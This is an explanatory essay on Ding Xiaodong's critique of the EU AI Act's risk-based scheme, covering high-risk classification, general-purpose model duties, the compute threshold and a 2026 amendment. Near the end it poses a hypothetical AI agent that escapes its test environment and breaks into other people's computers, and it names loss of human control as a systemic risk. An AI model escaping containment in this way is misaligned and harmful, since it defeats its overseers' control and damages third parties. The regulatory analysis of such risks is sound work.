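# Ding Xiaodong on the EU AI Act and risk-based AI regulation

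## Ding's 2024 article and the law it examines

Ding Xiaodong (丁晓东) is a law professor at Renmin University of China in Beijing who writes on personal data and artificial intelligence. His 2024 article *人工智能风险的法律规制* ("The Legal Regulation of AI Risk") examined the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, usually called the AI Act. Ding argued that the EU was wrong to try to govern every kind of AI risk through one general scheme, and that China should regulate AI according to where and how people use it. The article appeared in *Law Science* (法律科学), the journal of the Northwest University of Political Science and Law in Xi'an.

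Ding took a first degree in electronics and communication engineering at Sun Yat-sen University, then law doctorates from Peking University and Yale. At Renmin he is also deputy director of the Future Rule of Law Institute. He translated the whole regulation into Chinese, as *欧盟《人工智能法》译文全文* (2024), so the criticism in his article draws on clause-by-clause knowledge of the law. Three students helped proofread the translation, and Ding asked readers to send corrections.

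Ding's other work from this time also shows a dislike of all-or-nothing schemes. In *Deconstruction and Reconstruction of Copyright*, Ding (2024) proposed that the law protect works made by AI according to the function of each copyright rule, instead of applying all of the rules or none.

In the *Law Science* article, Ding argues that the main concern of AI law has shifted from substitution to risk. Legislation like the AI Act distinguishes product risk (that a product containing AI will harm health or safety) from fundamental-rights risk (that an AI system will infringe rights such as equality or privacy). It grades risk as prohibited, high, limited or minimal, and adds special provisions for generative AI and large models. Ding accepts that the classification is reasonable but finds an internal tension in it. He considers the grading unscientific and rigid, and the treatment of large models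 not entirely reasonable. He attributes all these problems to the pursuit of uniform regulation (统一化规制). He concludes that China should not simply copy the EU, but should hold to contextual regulation (场景化规制) and aim its rules at whoever uses an AI system or at the product that contains it. For AI systems themselves and the companies behind them, he thinks the law should concentrate on national security and major public safety and leave the rest to self-regulation. It should also treat companies and public authorities separately, and deal with the risks that companies create mainly after the fact, through tort law, which requires someone who wrongfully causes harm to compensate the victim.

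The article has abstracts in Chinese and English that differ in substance. Ding explains only in the English one that "contextual" means supervision by industry, sector and existing legal relationship. He also blames an *excessive* pursuit of uniformity in the English abstract, but omits "excessive" in the Chinese. This matters because an objection to excessive uniformity is easier to reconcile with a modest set of common rules for all AI than an objection to uniformity as such.

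### From substitution to risk

Early legal writing on AI asked what the law should do when a machine takes over a role that the law had assumed a person would fill. In *The Developing Law of AI*, the American law professor Margot Kaminski (2023) drew the same contrast a year before Ding. She used the term "substitution effect", citing the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Ryan Calo, and gave three standard cases. She asked what happens to the driver's liability for a crash when software drives the car, to the doctor's liability when a program recommends the treatment, and to justice when a program replaces the judge. Such questions led scholars to compare what humans and machines each do well, argue over who should bear responsibility, and in some cases ask whether an AI system could be a legal person.

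Each of those questions is about how to repair a relationship that the law already covers, such as the one between a driver and a pedestrian, once one of the parties has gone. The risk problem starts instead from harm spread across many people. Suppose that many employers screen job applicants with the same software, which slightly underrates one group. A rejected applicant will probably never find out, and could hardly prove that the software caused the rejection, but the total damage across a labour market may be large. Kaminski gives similar reasons why regulators have turned away from individual lawsuits: the harms of AI tend to be systemic and to occur at scale, their causes are hard to trace, and some of them still lie in the future. Regulators borrowed from environmental law, which had faced similar difficulties with pollution.

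They borrowed risk regulation, a term Kaminski uses in a fairly narrow sense. An expert agency usually runs it, and courts play a smaller part. It acts before damage occurs and tries to reduce harm across a population, seldom compensating individuals. It generally assumes that society will use the technology and only needs to make it safer. Kaminski contrasts this with bans, which try to prevent a harm altogether, and with liability, which compensates people afterwards, although she thinks good risk regulation should contain some of both.

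She also warns in her paper that risk regulation brings what she calls "policy baggage", problems already familiar from other fields. Regulators have to measure things that are hard to measure. When they decide to regulate a technology's risks, they also tend to accept, without much debate, that it should be used at all. The method suits harms to dignity, autonomy, privacy or equality poorly, because these wrong a person even when no one can quantify the loss.

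Kaminski and Ding both describe AI law's turn to risk regulation and are uneasy about it, but they want different changes. Kaminski, writing in April 2023 about a draft of the AI Act, thought the new laws were too light and relied too much on impact assessments, in which a company examines the likely effects of its own system. She wanted regulators to use stronger tools as well. Ding thinks the finished Act is too uniform and too rigid, and would leave much of what providers do to self-regulation. Accepting that AI law has become risk law is not by itself a reason to agree with either of them.

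Kaminski's paper partly supports both sides of the debate over a single general AI law. She compares writing such a law to writing a general law of privacy, because a diagnostic tool, a self-driving car and a program that predicts school grades work in very different settings, can cause very different kinds of harm and seem to belong to different branches of law. This is close to Ding's argument for regulating AI by context. But she also observes that some worries recur wherever people use AI: systems are opaque, they let people escape accountability, they repeat existing discrimination, and one failure can set off others. Regulators had increasingly come to think that these shared worries might justify a common baseline, and a defender of the AI Act would begin with that argument.

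Ding's remedy relies on tort law and "existing legal relationships," which the substitution debate also drew on. If China followed his advice, much of the burden of AI risk would return to the bodies of law that risk regulation was meant to supplement, though he does not draw this conclusion in the abstract.

### What the AI Act contains

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the final text, dated 13 June 2024, has 113 articles and 13 annexes. The Act's aims under Article 1 are to improve the working of the EU's internal market, promote trustworthy and human-centred AI, protect health, safety and fundamental rights (including democracy, the rule of law and the environment), and support innovation. The legislators also combined two legal bases, the Union's power to harmonise its market and its power to protect personal data. The text therefore firmly supports Ding's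 distinction between product risk and fundamental-rights risk.

Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a rare but deadly failure and a common but mild one can both count as serious. The definition gives no formula for combining the two quantities and no separate version for rights. Engineers can estimate both quantities for a machine that might crush a hand, using tests and accident records. If a system treats one ethnic group worse than another, they may be able to count the cases, but severity has no obvious unit. Kaminski's objection about unmeasurable harms applies here. One way to reconstruct the "internal tension" that Ding finds in the Act is that it uses a single concept of risk, suited to product safety, for rights as well.

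The Act places most duties on either providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. A software company that sells a program for ranking job applicants is a provider, and the employer that runs the program is a deployer. The Act can treat the employer as the provider, for example if it puts its own trademark on a high-risk system. When Ding writes that regulation should aim at the "user" (应用者) of AI, he means someone close to the Act's deployer.

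The Act then treats AI systems differently according to what they are for. Following Ding, one can describe the result as four risk tiers.

The Act's top risk category covers prohibited practices, such as social scoring. Article 5 forbids systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. Ding's translation uses 场景 for "setting", the same word from which he builds his term for contextual regulation. The word also appears in the definition of a system's "intended purpose", which includes the specific context of use. The Act therefore does take account of context, and Ding's complaint makes most sense as an objection that it does so too little and within a general scheme.

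The next tier is high-risk systems, such as software for ranking job applicants. A provider may sell these systems in the EU only if they meet the requirements of Chapter III of the Act, on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Limited-risk systems are mainly subject to transparency duties. For example, the provider of a customer-service chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The minimal-risk tier covers all other systems, such as spam filters, and the Act imposes almost no specific duties on them.

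This four-level scheme is partly the work of commentators. Article 1 lists prohibitions, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency rules for certain systems and rules for general-purpose models, but does not number any tiers. Scholars count them differently. The Taiwanese legal scholar Kuo, in *人工智慧全面監管時代來臨* ("Has the Era of Comprehensive AI Regulation Arrived?"), has the same four levels as Ding, from unacceptable to minimal or no risk. Wang Tianfan (2024), in *人工智能监管的路径选择* ("Choosing a Path for AI Regulation"), also counts four, but they are banned systems, high-risk systems, other systems and general-purpose models. The top tier fits awkwardly in any such list, because Kaminski contrasts risk regulation with bans, among other things.

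Late in the drafting, the legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act essentially defines such a model as one that can competently perform many different tasks and that others can build into many different systems. These models typically learn from very large amounts of data by self-supervision, meaning that the data itself supplies the right answers, such as the next word of a text. Large language models are the familiar example, and Ding's remarks on "large models" concern this part of the law. General-purpose models fit badly into tiers that depend on purpose, because the same model may draft letters in one office and rank job applicants in another, and its provider may not know about either use. The legislators therefore placed duties directly on the model's provider, however the model is used.

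In June 2026 the EU adopted its first amendment to the Act, which postponed two groups of duties for high-risk systems but kept the Act's structure. *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控研究报告* (2026), a compliance study for Chinese companies from East China University of Political Science and Law, still describes four layers with separate rules for models.

### Why Chinese scholars were reading it

The practical reason for Chinese interest was that the law applies beyond Europe. Article 2 covers providers anywhere in the world that put a system or model on the EU market, as well as providers and deployers outside the Union if people in the Union use the system's output. A company in Shenzhen can fall under the Act without an office in Europe.

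The other reason was that China was considering an AI law of its own. In 2024 a Beihang University journal brought together specialists from several institutions to debate what such a law should contain. In a note introducing Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法* (2024) ("An AI Law"), the journal's editors wrote that speeding up legislation had become the mainstream view among scholars, but that its aims, structure and specific rules remained in dispute. Groups of academics had already published full drafts of a Chinese statute, but the government had not. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, there was still no official draft in 2026, though the national legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026 both mention AI legislation.

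While the question remained open in China, the EU Act attracted keen interest there. Zhu Yue of Tongji University translated the January 2024 version as soon as the EU institutions had settled it. Ding worked from the final text of June. European and Chinese experts discussed the Act at a 2024 roundtable that drew an online audience of nearly 6,000, according to the University of Hong Kong (HKU).

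Much of the Chinese writing treated the Act as a possible model and asked how much of it to adopt. Su Kezhen and Shen Wei (2024), in *欧盟人工智能治理方案会产生“布鲁塞尔效应”吗* ("Will the EU's AI Governance Scheme Produce a 'Brussels Effect'?"), considered whether the EU's AI rules would spread abroad through the pull of the European market, as its data protection rules had. They thought competition between regulators, each building on the strengths of its own industry, might hinder this. They still wanted China to align its rules with the emerging global consensus and to have both a general AI law and special ones. Wang recommended a similar mixture.

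Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) also appealed to context in *人工智能立法* ("AI Legislation"). They counted rigid regulation among the faults of China's existing approach and wanted controls that adjust to the context of use. But their programme drew on European experience, and they proposed a statute with a general part followed by specific ones. They saw a general law and attention to context as belonging together, whereas Ding sets uniform and contextual regulation against each other, which makes his position harder to defend than theirs.

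## Risk tiers and high-risk systems

Most of the AI Act's duties fall on high-risk systems, so Ding's criticism of the risk grading depends largely on how a system enters that tier. Under Article 6, in both the original and Ding's translation, a system can enter through product safety law or through a list of uses.

### How a system becomes high-risk

The product route, in Article 6(1), builds on existing EU safety laws, listed in Annex I, for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must pass an assessment by an outside body before sale. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The Act's requirements apply directly to systems covered by the laws in Section A of the annex. Hardly any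 apply directly to systems covered by Section B, which includes laws on cars and aircraft, and the EU is to write similar requirements into those laws instead.

The other route to high-risk status, in Article 6(2), is through Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Under essential services, for instance, it includes programs that score people's creditworthiness but leaves out those that detect financial fraud. A program with a listed use is high-risk unless an exemption applies, and nobody has to show that the particular program is dangerous.

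The exemptions are in Article 6(3). A system with a listed use escapes the tier if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and does one of four limited jobs:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgment;
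- it prepares the ground for an assessment.

The German labour lawyer Wolfgang Däubler (2024), in *《欧盟人工智能法案》的背景、主要内容与评价* ("The EU AI Act: Background, Main Content and Evaluation"), gave the example of software that checks whether a job application is complete. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will work. The exemptions also do not apply to systems classified as high-risk through the product route.

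The provider decides whether its own system is exempt. It must document its reasons and register the system before selling it, and the authorities can later disagree. Däubler doubted that anyone could say with confidence when a task is "narrow" or merely "preparatory", and expected that the courts would have to decide. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with examples by 2 February 2026, but it was still consulting on a draft in July, according to the East China University of Political Science and Law study.

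### Two examples

A hospital heart monitor might have an AI component that recognises dangerous rhythms and sounds an alarm. This is a safety component because a missed alarm would endanger the patient. Medical-device law, which is listed in Section A of Annex I, requires an independent organisation, known as a notified body, to assess such a monitor. The component is therefore high-risk. If the law let the manufacturer certify the monitor without a notified body, as it does for many simple devices, the component would not be high-risk by this route.

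A program that reads CVs and ranks job applicants falls under Annex III, which covers recruitment software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. Ranking people by how well they are likely to perform is profiling, so the provider cannot use an exemption.

Both providers then have broadly the same duties. Under Article 9 they must manage risk throughout the system's life. They must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. They must then reduce these risks by design where they can and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before sale, they must also test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand. The monitor's maker might set a maximum rate of missed alarms, and the software company a maximum rate of wrongly rejected applicants.

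Article 10 requires the data used to train and test the system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also look for bias and take account of the setting in which people will use the system. Heart recordings taken mostly from men would be a problem for the monitor, and hiring records from a firm that rarely employed women would be a problem for the ranking program.

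Articles 11 to 13 require technical documentation, automatic logs and usable instructions. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and any logs it controls for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets a person, such as a nurse or recruiter, supervise the system effectively. That person should be able to understand the system's limits, notice the temptation to trust it too much, ignore its output and stop it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions, but the article sets no minimum figure.

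The two cases differ most in the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets these requirements before it goes on the market. A notified body examines the heart monitor's AI component as part of its normal assessment of the device. The ranking program's provider does the check itself. The East China University study explains that, among the systems in Annex III, only the biometric ones may need an outside assessor. An ordinary private employer also does not have to assess the program's effect on fundamental rights before using it, because that duty falls mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of credit-scoring and certain insurance systems.

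So the system that mainly threatens people's rights gets less outside scrutiny than the one that threatens their health. *The European Union’s AI Act*, a Cambridge University Press book chapter, similarly criticizes the Act for leaving critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers without adequate oversight.

### Product risk and fundamental-rights risk in one scheme

Ding finds an internal tension in the Act. If it comes from using one concept of risk for both products and rights, it is clearest in Article 9, which requires providers to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This question is familiar for the heart monitor, since every alarm misses some emergencies and medical-device law allows a manufacturer to argue that the benefits outweigh the risks. An acceptable amount of sex discrimination is much harder to define, because rejecting a qualified woman for being a woman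 is unlawful even if the program improves hiring on average.

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia, developed this objection in more detail in *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argued that an act either violates a fundamental right or does not, whereas risk comes in degrees. Risk analysis also tends to measure effects on society as a whole, so it can miss a severe wrong to one person when the average outcome is good. He traced the problem partly to the EU's lack of a general competence to harmonise human rights protection, which led legislators to put that protection into a law about the internal market.

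Combining the two kinds of risk can also cause problems for products. Some of the most accurate diagnostic models are the hardest to explain. Ebers points out that a manufacturer could defend such a model under medical-device law by showing that its benefits outweigh its opacity. It is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same defence, since the Act focuses on preventing harm and has no general test for weighing benefits against risks.

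Leufer and Hidvegi (2024) start from the same combination but raise a different concern. Their article in the *UCLA Law Review*'s online journal, *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, compares the Act with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which they regard as based on rights. They argue that the move from rights to risk makes the Act less able to protect people. Both had worked on AI policy at the digital-rights organisation Access Now. Before the Commission published its proposal, they and a colleague opposed the approach in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé, 2021), objecting to letting companies with an interest in selling AI carry out the risk assessment. This objection is hard to reconcile with Ding's position, because he would leave much of what providers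 do to self-regulation. A reader who accepts the UCLA critique has reason to doubt both the Act and Ding's alternative.

The contrast with the GDPR may be too sharp. *Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) argues that even in the GDPR, rights work in practice as a way to manage risks and balance interests. Pavlidis defends the AI Act on different grounds in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, arguing that fundamental rights serve as legal thresholds within its risk framework. Article 6(3) gives him some support, since a significant risk to rights is enough to keep a system in the high-risk tier. But the provider makes the initial estimate of whether a risk is "significant". On this reading, the tension Ding finds is real, at least in Article 9, but separate laws would not necessarily remove it. For example, a hospital program that works less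 well for one ethnic group endangers both health and equality, whichever law covers it.

### Is the grading unscientific and rigid?

Ebers offers the most evidence for Ding's charge that the grading is unscientific. He reports that the Commission relied heavily on public consultations when it drafted the Act, and admitted that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the member states' governments then added more prohibited and high-risk uses with little explanation. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and largely arbitrary. He draws on Grozdanovski and De Cooman's *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* (2023), which found that regulators had taken little interest in statistics about harm. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, supported Ebers's research, and such companies have an interest in lighter rules. But he says the views are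 his own, and this part of his case also rests on other scholars' work.

Vargas and De Gregorio observe that EU risk regulation in digital policy once relied on scientific evidence but increasingly rests on constitutional values, such as fundamental rights and democracy. Legislators can reasonably decide on that basis to regulate hiring software without first measuring how many people it has harmed. But a law that grades risks also compares them, and values alone do not show whether hiring software is more dangerous than some use that Annex III omits.

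A hypothetical case can test the charge that the Act is rigid. Suppose two programs screen job applicants and each wrongly rejects 1% of them, which is five people for a program that screens 500 and 5,000 for one that screens 500,000. Both are high-risk because Annex III covers this use, and neither qualifies for an exemption because both profile applicants. The Act therefore places them in the same tier even though the second harms a thousand times as many people.

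One can defend this result because, for any single applicant, the probability and severity of harm are the same in both cases. Each of the five people wronged by the small program has as strong a complaint as any of the 5,000 wronged by the large one. Small numbers also make discrimination harder to detect. Suppose a fifth of the applicants belong to one ethnic group. If mistakes fall at random, three or more of the five will affect that group about 6% of the time, so even that imbalance is weak evidence of bias. Among 5,000 mistakes, a similar imbalance could hardly be chance. Reducing the duties for programs with fewer applicants would therefore relax them where bias is hardest to detect.

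Still, risk regulation exists largely to reduce harm across a population, and on that view it is odd that a thousandfold difference does not change the tier. The exemptions make this odder, because a program that only checks whether applications are complete might be exempt as a narrow procedural task. If it handled 500,000 applications and wrongly discarded 1% of them, 5,000 people would also lose their chance, although its provider would then struggle to show that it posed no significant risk.

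The Commission does consider scale when it revises the list in Annex III. Under Article 7, the criteria for adding or changing uses include how widely people use a system and how many it could affect. This answers part of Ding's objection, since the list can change without a new law. But the criteria apply to kinds of use and do not distinguish one recruitment program from another. The Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. It can remove a use only if the systems no longer pose a significant risk and the overall level of protection does not fall, so it would have difficulty exempting small recruitment programs as a group.

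The Act leaves more room for adjustment inside the high-risk tier. Human oversight under Article 14 must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and "appropriate" accuracy under Article 15 could mean a stricter standard for a program that screens half a million people. Article 17 is less helpful because it adjusts quality management to the size of the provider's organisation, and a company with ten employees may sell a program that screens far more people than a large company's does.

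Ebers considers this flexibility important. Like Ding, he objects to fixed categories. He notes that Annex III can cover harmless tools, such as software that finds duplicate records, and leave the provider to prove that they are exempt, while a health app that does not count as a medical device may face almost no duties despite real dangers to patients. But Ebers thinks that risk-based regulation is the right approach and that the EU can repair much of the Act through guidelines, technical standards and the Commission's powers to amend it. He wants the Commission to weigh benefits separately from risks and base the categories on evidence. This seems a better response to the screening case than abandoning the tiers, because the problem there is the lack of attention to scale. Ebers accepts, however, that guidelines cannot resolve every conflict between the Act and sector laws, and that some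 of those laws will need revision.

### The 2026 amendment

None of this has been tested in practice, because the main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November 2025, led to a postponement. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved it on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, a delay of twelve months.

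The amendment also generally allows a provider that lawfully sold a given type and model of high-risk system before the relevant date to keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Two similar recruitment programs that private employers use could therefore be subject to different requirements because one reached the market a week earlier.

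The official explanation for the delay is that technical standards, national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were late. Companies would have had to comply without the tools they needed, at a higher cost than the legislators had expected. In proposing the change, the Commission also cited competitiveness and lighter regulatory burdens. Ding objects to the design of the scheme, whereas the legislators said they wanted its "effective, simple and uniform application".

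Other parts of the amendment come closer to his view. The legislators moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B and described this as a "sectoral approach". Machinery law will now contain the requirements for AI in machines, although the Commission must keep protection consistent with the AI Act. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws already protect people as well as the Act does, so that those laws can replace some of the Act's duties. The legislators also narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude parts that serve only convenience or performance and whose failure would not endanger anyone. They conceded that the old definition could extend the high-risk tier further than the risks justified.

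These changes all concern products, which existing sector laws could regulate instead. They give some support to Ding's preference for regulating by industry, but only for products. The legislators left Annex III unchanged, so the two screening programs will still be in the same tier when its duties begin to apply in December 2027.

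## General-purpose models and who should be regulated

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate chapter on general-purpose models. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, the policy researcher Risto Uuk (2026) explains that the Commission deliberately regulated applications rather than the underlying models. It did not fully anticipate models that could each support thousands of applications.

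ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while legislators were still working on the law, and Parliament responded with a radically different proposal. Carme Artigas, who led the negotiations, recalled the conflict at the 2024 roundtable recorded in the Philip K. H. Wong Centre for Chinese Law's *Will the EU's AI Act Have a 'Brussels Effect' on China?* (2024). She said the negotiators wanted to keep the principle of regulating risky uses rather than the technology itself, and settled on minimum transparency rules for models. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a think-tank paper, describes the result as a parallel regime added to an originally context-specific framework. The rules for models are therefore a late departure from an approach closer to Ding's own.

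### Duties of model providers

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever its customers do with the model. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model and give this documentation to the authorities on request. It must also give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. Finally, it must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content.

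Providers that release a model and its weights (the numbers set during training) under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. Under Article 54, most providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there before they put a model on the market.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the systems built on these models. Article 55 additionally requires providers of models in this class to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI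 Office, which is part of the Commission; and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against intruders.

### The compute threshold

Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A common estimate of this number is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

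Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes 3.6 × 10^25, well above it. At 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also cross it if its provider used about 24 trillion tokens.

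The formula is only a rough guide. The threshold applies to cumulative training compute, so later training to improve the model counts too. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. If the larger model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10^24.

The Commission's guidelines use a far lower figure to help decide which models are general-purpose. They generally include a model if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A model with only 2 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would exceed that figure.

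At the roundtable, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, called the 10^25 threshold too high. He expected smaller models to become more powerful and regulators to face long legal battles over dangerous models below the threshold. Artigas conceded that compute was an imperfect indicator, but thought it separated large models like GPT-4 from the rest and the big companies above the threshold could easily handle the duties. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run of that size at tens of millions of euros.

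A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of users, and can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Hacker mentioned lowering it as one possible adjustment.

### Ding's objection and his alternative

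Ding calls the Act's treatment of generative AI and large models "not entirely reasonable" (不尽合理) in his Chinese abstract and "unreasonable" in the English one. Neither abstract explains why. He proposes regulating the user or the finished product and leaving providers mostly to regulate themselves, which suggests he thinks the Act is wrong to attach duties to a model before anyone knows what it will do.

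The two models above support his case. Suppose a company uses the larger one only to translate restaurant menus, while a hospital uses the smaller one to decide which emergency patients to treat first. The larger model's provider has all the duties in Article 55 and the smaller model's provider has none of them, though the hospital's use is plainly more dangerous. The amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to either use. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds the uncertainty about these models into the law, rather than resolving it, by making systemic risk a flexible and uncertain category.

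But the Act still covers the hospital's use. Annex III lists sorting emergency patients, so the provider of the triage system has the high-risk duties, whatever model is inside it. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk also takes on the provider's duties. This could apply to an employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants. Since the Act already regulates the use of models much as Ding wants, he has to show that its additional rules for model providers are unnecessary.

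### What a deployer can control

Suppose 1,000 employers use recruitment programs built on the same model, and the model slightly underrates applicants who took a career break. Each employer sees only the CVs that go in and the rankings that come out, and may have too few applicants to notice the pattern. An employer that does notice can change its instructions to the program or stop using it, but can't look at the training data or retrain the model. The model's provider could find the fault once and correct it for all 1,000 employers.

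A defender of Ding could reply that product law has long dealt with components in this way. A car manufacturer is responsible for the whole car, including brakes bought from a supplier, and makes the supplier meet its specifications. This works where the buyer can test the part and has some bargaining power. A small software company has little bargaining power over the few firms that make leading models, and a model with thousands of uses has no single specification to test it against. At the roundtable, Artigas said that smaller businesses using these models in high-risk settings inherit the risk and the responsibility, so developers need to give them the relevant information. Ding's plan depends on that information even more than the Act does, since he would place more of the burden on users, but he would apparently leave its disclosure to self-regulation.

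Some dangers also arise when there is no deployer to regulate, or when the deployer intends harm. A criminal who uses a model to break into computers will not carry out a risk assessment first. Thieves could copy a model's weights before its release. If a provider publishes the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons, it can't retrieve the copies. Hacker thought that as models become more powerful, the law might have to prohibit the open release of some of them and require providers to give access through their own servers.

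Some scholars therefore want much more regulation of the technology itself. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel (2024) argues for precautionary rules on AI itself, not just its applications, because the technology could advance suddenly and existing law is inadequate. In China, Liu Jinrui (2025) takes a position between Arbel's and Ding's in *生成式大模型沿人工智能价值链的风险共治* ("Shared Governance of Risks from Large Generative Models along the AI Value Chain"). Liu would put duties on the providers of large models, including rules on open-source release, and have several parties assess the risks when someone deploys a model for a high-risk purpose. This division of responsibility fits the recruitment example better than Ding's because it draws on both the employer's knowledge of the job and the provider's knowledge of the model.

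### How much the public-safety exception covers

Ding allows for some of these dangers, because he accepts legal rules for providers on national security and major public safety. Those categories easily cover a model that helps people make biological weapons or one that can attack power grids.

Much of Article 55 could therefore survive in his scheme. The code of practice that independent experts wrote for model providers in 2025 singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three could count as threats to major public safety, and manipulation might in serious cases. Testing, incident reporting and protection against theft are sensible responses to any of them. The Act's idea of systemic risk is still wider than Ding's exception, because it includes damage to fundamental rights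 and to society as a whole. His exception may be wider on national security, though, since the EU leaves that subject to its member states.

The exception would also need a way to identify the models it covers. Regulators can't tell whether a model endangers the public until somebody tests it, and they can't test every model, so they would need a first filter. Compute is one of the few things a developer can estimate before training starts. Carey's objection would also apply to Ding's version, because "major public safety" is no more precise than "systemic risk".

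Ding's disagreement with the EU may then be mostly about Article 53, whose duties apply to all general-purpose models, are lighter than those in Article 55, and have little to do with public safety. It is reasonable to argue for dropping the required copyright policy and public summary of training data, since other laws could cover them. But the case for dropping providers' duty to give information to companies that use their models is weak, because Ding's own approach would work badly without that information.

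### Enforcement in 2026

The duties for model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use its main enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and, under Article 101, fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) welcomed the possible benefits of acting before harm occurs, but saw open questions about whether the EU could enforce such rules.

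An accident during testing would be a hard test of these powers. Suppose a company is trying out an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with some independence, and the agent gets out of the test environment and breaks into other people's computers. The Commission would want to know how the company had contained and tested the model.

The Act may not cover such a test. Article 2(8), in the original and in Ding's translation, exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

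An agent that escapes from a closed test does not fit this definition well. The company could say that it was running a laboratory test and nobody meant to try the system in the real world. The Commission could answer that the exemption makes sense only while a test stays inside the laboratory, and this one reached other people's computers. If the model was unreleased, the company seems to have the better argument on the wording alone.

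The exemption covers only what happens before a model is placed on the EU market, so it is much weaker for a model already there. Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Once a company releases a model, the Commission could therefore ask how the company managed the risks of testing it. The duty to report serious incidents may help less, because it depends on consequences such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that causes no lasting damage might not qualify.

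Ding's distinction between providers and users matters less here, because the company that built the model also uses it. His approach could treat the company as a user and rely on existing law against computer intrusion, which applies whether or not a model is on the market. The owners of the affected computers could also seek compensation. But rules to stop another agent from escaping would have to come under his public-safety exception and apply before release. At the roundtable, Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University said that China and Europe both left models not yet on the market outside the law.

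## What China should and should not borrow

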